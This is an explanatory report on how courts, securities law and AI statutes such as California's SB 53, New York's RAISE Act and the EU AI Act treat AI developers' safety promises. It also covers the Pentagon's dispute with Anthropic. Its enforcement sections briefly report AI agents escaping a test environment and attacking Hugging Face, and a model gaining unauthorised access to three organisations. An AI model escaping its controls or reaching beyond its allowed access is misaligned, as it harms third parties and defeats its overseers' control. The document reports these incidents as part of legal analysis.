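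No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the suits may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That would not excuse an earlier false statement, but it might affect what the states can ask a court to stop.

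States have won $942 million from Meta with consumer protection claims similar to those against OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that covered claims by nearly every state and required stronger protections for children.

### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its investors gained stronger rights to challenge its statements than its customers have. A company offering shares must file a registration statement, which includes the *prospectus* that investors receive. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the offered shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Under securities law, a fact is material if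 a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The company is liable under Section 11 even if it made an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated properly. Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the registration took effect, so if Anthropic changed a passage after its preliminary filing of October 26, only the final version would matter. Investors can recover the fall in the shares' value, less any part that the company proves had another cause. They cannot recover for harm that a model does to anyone else.

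Anthropic's October filing has several kinds of safety statement:

- Its models write "a large and growing share of our code". This is a present fact that company records could confirm or refute.
- Its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". This is a warning about the future.
- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is mainly an opinion, and an opinion is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it or hides facts that undercut it.
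- Its legal structure reflects a "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. This is too general to test.

The first three come from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and the last is on the filing's cover.

In 1995, Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts. If a listed company labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, investors generally can't win damages over it. They also lose if they can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, where investors know least about the company. Anthropic therefore can't use this protection for its prospectus, though it can still rely on an older rule under which judges dismiss claims over a forecast if specific warnings accompanied it.

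Neither rule protects a company that describes a problem as only a possibility after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a claim against Facebook over its warning that someone might misuse users' data. They alleged that Facebook already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Anthropic's prospectus includes many sentences about what models "could" do, but the company told investors that criminals had already used AI in major cyberattacks, and it had disclosed its own models' unauthorised actions in July. To make a similar claim, an investor would need to find something important that Anthropic knew and did not disclose.

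Generic claims are also hard to use in securities cases. Goldman Sachs told investors that "our clients' interests always come first", and shareholders sued after regulators accused the bank of serious conflicts of interest. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the more generic a statement is, the less likely it is to have affected the share price. Two years later, an appeals court refused to let the shareholders sue as a group, which made the case hardly worth pursuing.

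Investors have had more success in court when a company backed its general claims with numbers. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that safety came first and published accident rates to support this. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Investors alleged that the rates were false, a judge let the case go ahead, and the company settled for $265 million. An AI developer that publishes safety test results takes on a similar risk, which is why those results deserve more trust than its general claims about safety.

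For statements outside the prospectus, such as Dario Amodei's essay of November 30, investors must normally prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They can even sue because a company was more cautious than they expected. Mowshowitz read the October filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company announced its training delay about five weeks later. If it had already decided on the delay when it sold the shares, a buyer could argue that it should have disclosed the decision. The shares rose on the news, so nobody has an obvious loss to claim, but the example shows that securities law protects investors' expectations rather than the public's safety.

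### Relying on a promise

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises that were never part of a contract, but not descriptions of present practice or statements of plans. The person suing must show that the company made a clear promise and should have expected people to act on it, and that they reasonably did so and suffered a loss. The court must also find that enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice. It may order the company to keep the promise or only to repay what the person lost.

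Courts are reluctant to find such a promise in public statements. In the 1980s the township of Ypsilanti, Michigan, gave General Motors tax relief for a factory, and in the early 1990s the company decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge ordered the company not to move it, but an appeals court reversed the order in 1993. The appeals court held that the company's statements about keeping jobs in Ypsilanti expressed hopes and were the usual talk of a business seeking a tax break.

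Courts are more likely to enforce a promise made to a particular person than a statement made to the public. Cecilia Barnes asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles of her that a former boyfriend had posted, and an employee told her by telephone that the company would deal with it. In 2009 a federal appeals court let her sue over that promise, but noted that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough.

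A safety framework looks more like a general policy. A recruit who turned down another job because of Anthropic's promise to pause could show a real loss, and the promise was fairly clear. But the company had called the policy a "living document" and published the procedure for amending it, so a court would probably ask why the recruit expected the promise to be permanent. The claim would be stronger if a manager had personally told the recruit that the company would never drop the promise.

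### Published standards as evidence of carelessness

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue the developer for negligence without having read its public statements. They have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, but they don't have to prove that anyone relied on a promise. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments to a precaution can become evidence of what reasonable care requires once experts approve of the precaution and it is common in the industry.

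Suppose someone used a chatbot without classifiers to make a biological weapon. The victims could point out that Anthropic had built such classifiers and considered the burden on its operations reasonable, which would make it hard for the chatbot's developer to argue that the precaution was impractical. But published statements can also help a defendant. A developer that lost its model weights to a hostile state could cite RAND's view that protection against the most capable states isn't currently possible.

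Common practice in an industry doesn't determine whether a company was negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for losing barges in a storm because its boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied them. By the same reasoning, a practice could be negligent even if every AI developer follows it.

A company's own rules don't determine what counts as reasonable care either. In 2002 Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial for Walmart after a customer slipped on a wet floor, because the jury had been told that the store's manual could set that standard. The court reasoned that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires and shouldn't be liable merely for falling short of it. The jury could still consider the manual as evidence. A developer's breach of its safety framework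 would probably count as evidence in the same way, whether the developer had described the precaution as a present practice or a future one.

The main obstacle for victims is proving causation. They must show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm, often when a criminal chose to misuse the model. Courts also rarely award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so an injured person has a better chance than a business that lost revenue in an AI outage.

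### Does liability make companies say less?

A company that can lose a lawsuit over a specific statement has a reason to write a vague one or nothing at all. Chakravorti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Lawyers have good reason to be cautious, since Goldman avoided liability over a slogan while Massey paid after publishing figures. Indiana's court reduced the incentive to stay vague or silent in negligence law by refusing to treat a high internal standard as a legal duty, but deception law makes no such allowance for a false claim.

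This objection is strongest when a company may stay silent. Securities law removes much of that choice, because a company selling shares must describe the main risks to its business and is liable for material omissions. The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Liability can encourage disclosure here, because each warning makes it harder for an investor to complain later.

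The law can also encourage too many warnings. Mowshowitz found that much of Anthropic's filing was repetitive boilerplate and that it discussed existential risk briefly. The State of AI, a commentary site, had predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. Anthropic did name existential risk directly, but Chakravorti found that the filing presents the harms as possible costs to the company. He proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering the harm to everyone else.

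A duty to disclose therefore requires a company to give information only on the subjects it covers, and it mainly helps the people it is meant to protect. A private company doesn't have to publish a prospectus, but some recent AI laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, whether or not they sell shares to the public.

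## What do the new AI laws add?

A law can make a safety framework binding even though the developer writes it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, and lets the state seek penalties if they don't. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. The European Union also requires developers to reduce the risks from their most capable models, so its regulator can object if a framework is too weak, as well as if a developer doesn't follow it.

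Under SB 53, a company must follow the practices described in its framework for as long as they remain there. In a blog post, "We test every new model for help with biological weapons before release" would only describe what the company does now. If the same sentence were in its framework, releasing an untested model would break the law. But the company writes its own framework and can replace the sentence with a weaker one.

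### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

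SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A framework under the law therefore doesn't have to cover privacy or a chatbot's effect on a teenager.

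Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a copy of the law's main section, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the section sets no minimum standard for any. A developer could write that it consults outside assessors when it considers them useful, and a breach of that rule would be hard to prove.

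A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. The report is due before or at release, whereas the voluntary pledges left the timing open. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after opening the model to the public. A large developer that did the same today would probably break SB 53, unless it could show that the early release was mainly for evaluating the model.

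SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers are also barred from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. California's attorney general can enforce these bans without showing that a false statement was likely to affect consumers' choices, which the Federal Trade Commission would have to show. But a developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

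*California § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies to a developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or makes a banned statement. The attorney general may struggle to detect a breach because developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

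### Weakening a framework lawfully

Suppose a developer's framework requires outside testing before every release, and the developer deletes the requirement because it decides the testers are too slow. SB 53 doesn't require it to ask permission or give notice first. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one, so "Outside testing was delaying our releases" might be enough.

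The developer could even release a model under the weaker rule before the public had seen that rule, although the report published with the model would have to disclose how far outsiders took part. But the developer can't skip the tests and change the framework afterwards, because the old rule would still have applied at release.

Anthropic would have met this requirement when it withdrew its promise to pause, because it published its reasons along with the new policy. xAI dropped its commitment to outside testing without a clear explanation, but SB 53 wasn't yet in force. The law would now require one for a material change of that kind. It makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework unnoticed, but does little to stop a company that is willing to defend the change in public.

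### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a framework for SB 53, on December 19, 2025. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company kept as a voluntary policy. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the framework explains how Anthropic evaluates risks from cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of a model. The framework includes material on cyberattacks that the voluntary policy's table of commitments omits.

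The two documents differ clearly in how Anthropic must handle an amendment.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for publishing a change | The day the change takes effect | 30 days after a material change |
| Explanation | A change log recording the differences | A published justification |
| Source of the duty | Anthropic's own policy | SB 53 |
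| If Anthropic misses the deadline | No penalty in the policy | Up to $1 million per violation |

The voluntary policy gives the public earlier notice, but the attorney general can more easily enforce the later deadline. The policy's most valuable promises, including the two to delay development in certain competitive situations, are also harder to enforce if they appear only there. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its "own frontier AI framework", but doesn't require that compliance framework to contain any promise to delay. If Anthropic broke a promise to delay that appeared only in its voluntary policy, it could argue that it had still complied with its framework.

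That argument might fail because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policy seems to fit that definition. No court has decided whether a company can choose which of its policies counts as its framework. The ban on misleading statements also isn't limited to compliance documents, so Anthropic would risk violating it by telling the public that it was following its voluntary policy when it wasn't.

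A company may have two documents for reasons other than avoiding the law. If it faces a penalty for breaking any safety promise, it has an incentive to promise only what it is sure to deliver. A separate voluntary policy lets it set harder goals without that risk, but readers may assume the legal duty covers both documents.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments brought the act into line with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department may be able to specify in more detail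 what developers must disclose, whereas California's attorney general can only enforce the statute as written.

Other changes weakened the act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act omits this limit on conduct, which a company couldn't have amended. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

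| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| Main developers covered | Revenue over $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | The same revenue threshold | Any developer of a model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
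| Changes to a framework | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Modelled on California's rule | Under the Code, send to the Commission within five business days, with a change log |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

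The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can't change these duties because they are set by legislation. The act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

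Signing the Code is voluntary, but the act's duties apply either way. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the act, while other developers must prove that their own methods are adequate. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

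Under that chapter, a signatory writes its own framework and decides how much risk it will accept. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the chapter, combines sample wording with blank sections for the developer to fill in. The Code limits how the developer may change its framework. The framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art", and each update needs a change log explaining how and why the text changed. The developer must also give the Commission the unredacted version.

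The Commission can therefore ask whether a change leaves the public with too little protection. If a developer dropped outside testing from its framework, for instance, the Commission could argue that the framework was no longer state of the art, or that the developer was no longer reducing its risks as the act requires. But the state of the art can shift. If all the leading developers weakened their safeguards together, the Commission would have fewer good examples to compare them with.

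Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3 percent. The gap is wider for larger companies because California's limit is a fixed amount. California's total could exceed $1 million, however, because it is uncertain how many violations a court would count.

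### Enforcement up to December 2026

California does not appear to have won a penalty under SB 53 yet, although OpenAI has faced at least two public accusations of breaking it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier checked the Seoul commitments, argued that OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its framework required. In its defense, OpenAI said that the wording of the framework, which it had written itself, was ambiguous and that it had understood the requirement to apply only to more autonomous models.

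The group's second accusation, about the Astra models, was that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is right, a prosecutor would have an unusually simple case, because it is much easier to prove that a document wasn't published than that a safeguard was inadequate.

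By then OpenAI was under investigation. In July, agents running on its experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. He was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with the state's laws (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

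In mid-November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and did not follow its internal policies. It also says OpenAI had admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing the investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

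The complaint alleges conduct much like what SB 53 was written to penalise, but its title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. One likely reason is that SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties, whereas a court can order a company to stop a nuisance. The attack on Hugging Face may also not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

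Four advocacy groups used the same unfair competition law in November to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, not damages. Private plaintiffs can't collect SB 53's penalties, and they must show they lost money or property. An organisation that spent money responding to the conduct may be able to show this, but the defendants will probably contest it.

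The attack also exposed a gap in the duty to report incidents. As enacted, SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so a company might not have to report a website attack that injured nobody. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

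The European Commission is examining the same attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the first requests to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

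The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6. A spokesperson said it was "currently assessing the replies received" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January.

Both companies have a plausible defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But the act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", and that requirement would mean little if it excluded everything before release. The Commission could also argue that the incidents reveal poor risk assessment for models already on sale. SB 53 avoids most of this dispute because a framework must expressly cover internal use, and large developers must send the state regular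 summaries of the risks from that use.

### Arguments over self-written rules

Supporters argue that lawmakers can't write detailed safety rules that will stay useful. For example, a statute requiring Anthropic's early tests of biological knowledge would have been out of date within a few years. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures" and for exempting smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. It also argued that under the law, transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). The publication rule supports that claim, though developers could still abandon their commitments openly.

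When a company must disclose its framework and follow it, investigators can also compare the framework with the company's records, and employees have a clear basis for reporting a breach.

The main objection is that a law of this kind enforces weak promises as readily as strong ones. A developer could comply with SB 53 without improving on the low scores that researchers gave the frameworks published after Seoul. California's legislature seems to have understood this limitation, since its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

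Lawmakers also dropped mandatory independent audits from California's SB 53 and raised its revenue threshold to $500 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the bill passed. Audits could have made self-written rules more demanding by checking each year whether a developer was following its framework. Without them, enforcement depends on employees, watchdogs and an attorney general who may learn of a breach only after an incident.

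The objection is weaker for the accusations against OpenAI, which are mostly that it didn't do what it had told the public it would do. SB 53 suits that kind of case fairly well, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

Congress could override the state laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the government would need a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

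Two drafts in Congress would set federal rules for AI and limit state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

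The Senate draft would replace developers' self-written rules with an outside judgment about safety, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act provides. The House draft is closer to the state laws, so the public might lose state enforcement without getting a stricter standard. Anthropic says Congress should not preempt state law unless a rigorous federal system replaces it. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the differences between states to survive November's midterm elections, although the new Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers from January, might pass a federal standard.

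## Which legal forms make a commitment hard to withdraw?

Under California's SB 53, a developer can drop a safety promise if it publishes its reasons. A developer that wants outsiders to rely on a promise for longer has to give up some of its freedom to change it. Businesses, charities and patent owners have long had legal tools for doing this. Most require the developer to get someone else's agreement before it changes or drops the promise. Others make breaking the promise expensive.

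### The forms compared

| Form | Who can enforce it | Can the company change it alone? | Usual remedy | Cost of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated contract without one-sided amendment | The other party | No, but it may be able to end the contract | Damages, sometimes a court order | Damages and a lost customer; little once the term is over |
| Contract with rights for third parties | The other party and the outsiders it names | Generally not once the outsiders have relied on it | The same | Claims from many more people |
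| Irrevocable licence or patent pledge | Anyone using the licensed material, usually as a defence | Not for what it has already licensed | The company loses if it sues | The company can't buy its way out |
| Restricted gift or charitable trust | The attorney general, sometimes the donor | No, it needs the donor's or a court's approval | An order to restore the money or use it properly | The whole gift, since the company no longer owns it |
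| Charter term needing a separate vote | Shareholders, including the class with the vote | No | A court cancels the change | Whatever it takes to win that vote |
| Settlement with a regulator | The regulator | No, it needs the regulator's or a court's approval | Penalties for each violation | Penalties until the order expires |
| Agreed damages or escrow | The other party | No | A fixed sum | That sum |

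A negotiated contract binds a company only while it lasts. Most contracts end after a few years, and many let either side leave earlier. American courts also prefer to award money rather than order a company to perform, so a company can sometimes decide it would rather break a promise and pay damages than keep it.

People outside a contract can usually enforce it only if the parties meant them to, and most commercial contracts rule this out. But a developer's contract with a hospital could let patients sue if the developer trained on their records. Under a 1999 English statute, the parties generally can't cancel such a right once the outsider has accepted it or has foreseeably relied on it, unless the contract lets them. American courts apply a similar rule.

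A licence is harder to withdraw if it expressly says it is irrevocable. In January 2023 Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons*, planned to withdraw an open licence that other publishers had relied on since 2000. The licence said it was "perpetual" but did not say it was "irrevocable", and lawyers disagreed about whether the company could end it. After protests, Wizards released its core rules under a Creative Commons licence that is expressly irrevocable. AI developers also grant irrevocable permission when they publish a model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. They can't later withdraw permission to use that model, though they can keep their next one private.

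Patent owners sometimes promise publicly not to sue people who use their patents. Tesla did this for its electric vehicle patents in 2014 and later described the pledge as irrevocable, though it protects only companies that act "in good faith" as Tesla defines it. In *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015), law professor Jorge Contreras argued that in promissory estoppel cases, courts should presume that others relied on a pledge made to a whole market, much as securities law presumes that investors relied on a share price that reflected public information.

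If courts accepted this theory for safety frameworks, a recruit or customer would no longer have to prove personal reliance. But the theory fits patents better, because manufacturers invest in factories on the strength of a patent pledge, whereas most people whom a safety framework protects have never read it. A patent pledge is also easier to use in court, because the patent owner has to sue first and the manufacturer can then raise the pledge as a defence. Someone relying on a promise not to train has to discover the breach and bring the case.

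A company can also prevent itself from withdrawing a promise by giving away the promised asset. In 2023, OpenAI promised computing power to its superalignment team. If it had given the money for that computing power to an independent charity, and restricted the gift to the team's research, OpenAI's managers could not have turned down the team's requests for chips. The gift would have been very large, which helps explain why companies prefer to announce a percentage.

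A company's charter can protect a promise by requiring a separate group to approve any change. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust have this kind of approval power over some decisions. The requirement must also cover indirect changes, such as those made through a merger. In a 1998 case involving Avatex, Delaware's Supreme Court let preferred shareholders vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights, because the charter gave them a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without those words, a company may be able to merge into a new one whose charter lacks the protection.

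A settlement with a regulator lasts as long as the regulator wants it to. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cited the administration's AI policy and set the order aside, a decision in which neither Rytr's customers nor the people misled by fake reviews had a vote.

Agreed damages are a sum, fixed in the contract, that a company owes if it breaches. They help when a loss is real but hard to measure. American courts enforce the sum if it is a reasonable estimate and refuse if it is a penalty. A company can still choose to break the commitment and pay. In December 2023, Adobe abandoned its plan to buy the design company Figma and paid it the $1 billion their contract required. With escrow, the company deposits the money with a neutral party beforehand, so the other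 side doesn't have to collect it from an unwilling or insolvent company.

Insolvency weakens most of these forms. A bankrupt company can usually abandon a continuing contract, leaving the other party with a claim for money that may be worth very little. Licences are better protected. The US Supreme Court held in 2019 that a bankrupt company can't take back the rights it granted in a trademark licence by abandoning the licence, and a statute gives similar protection to licensees of patents and copyrights.

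### From a description to an enforceable promise

"We do not train on your conversations" describes a practice. A developer could turn it into an enforceable promise in four steps. The first is to make it a commitment with a clear scope:

> We will not use your conversations to train any AI model, or let anyone else do so, unless you first turn on a setting that is off by default.

"Will not" covers the future. "Any AI model" avoids the doubt over whether VSCO's promise covered only generative AI, and the reference to anyone else stops the company from passing the data to a partner. The user controls the exception, and clicking past a preset switch does not count as agreement. The contract should define "conversations" to include uploaded files, material from connected apps, ratings and anything derived from these, even after the company removes names. If the developer wants to train safety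 classifiers on flagged chats, it has to write that exception here, where users can see it.

The second step gives the sentence legal force:

> This promise is part of our contract with you and prevails over anything else we publish.

Without this clause, a promise on a help page may fall outside the contract, as the "Full stop" promise by VSCO's chief executive did. The ranking also stops a product-specific document from allowing what the main terms forbid.

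Next, the developer gives up its power to change the promise alone:

> We can change this promise only if you expressly agree, and no change will apply to earlier conversations. We will not close or restrict your account because you refuse. The promise continues after you leave and binds anyone who acquires our business or your data.

The clause on refusal matters most, because if the developer could close the account of anyone who rejected new terms, it would be offering users the same choice that Meta offered publishers. The developer would have to keep the old terms in force for users who declined, which is inconvenient but feasible, since banks and insurers do it routinely. It might reasonably limit this protection to a fixed period, such as two years.

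The last step deals with proof and remedies:

> An independent auditor will check each year whether we have kept this promise, and we will publish its report. If we break it, we will delete the conversations, retrain or withdraw any model we trained on them, and pay you $200 or your actual loss, whichever is greater. You may sue in court, alone or with others, and no other limit on our liability applies.

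A user can't see a model's training data, so without an audit most breaches would go unnoticed. With the fixed sum, users don't have to prove what a stolen paragraph was worth. The sum is a minimum, whereas VSCO's $100 was part of a maximum. Users also need to be able to sue together, because few people would hire a lawyer to recover $200.

The remedies could also be excessive. If a software fault let ten million users' chats into a training run, the developer would owe $2 billion and might have to withdraw a model that had cost as much to build. A court might call the payment a penalty. A more realistic draft would cap the total payment and require the developer to withdraw a model only for deliberate or large breaches.

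A developer that doesn't train on conversations would lose almost nothing by taking the first two steps, so a company that refuses them probably wants to keep the option of doing so. Refusing the last two is weaker evidence, because an honest company could also fear the consequences of a mistake.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government put pressure on Anthropic over a contractual limit on the use of its AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used versions built for national security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's ordinary policy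 restricted, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic relied entirely on the contract to enforce these two bans. Once it had delivered a model, it could not alter the model, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have known if the Pentagon had broken either ban.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it still demanded the right to do so. Publishers had objected to Meta's terms because they did not want to rely on a description of present intentions, and here an AI developer raised the same objection.

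Both sides had serious arguments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported this claim in a court brief, arguing that current law doesn't adequately protect Americans from AI surveillance. If they are right, a restriction to "lawful" uses rules out much less than most people would expect. Amodei also argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions.

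The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people running operations. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception. Requiring consent could be unworkable during a missile attack, even if it would be reasonable for a change to a privacy policy.

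On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a revised draft of the contract.

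Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. The Pentagon instead used two statutes on supply chain risk, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
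| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Court's view of the motive | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | To respond to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
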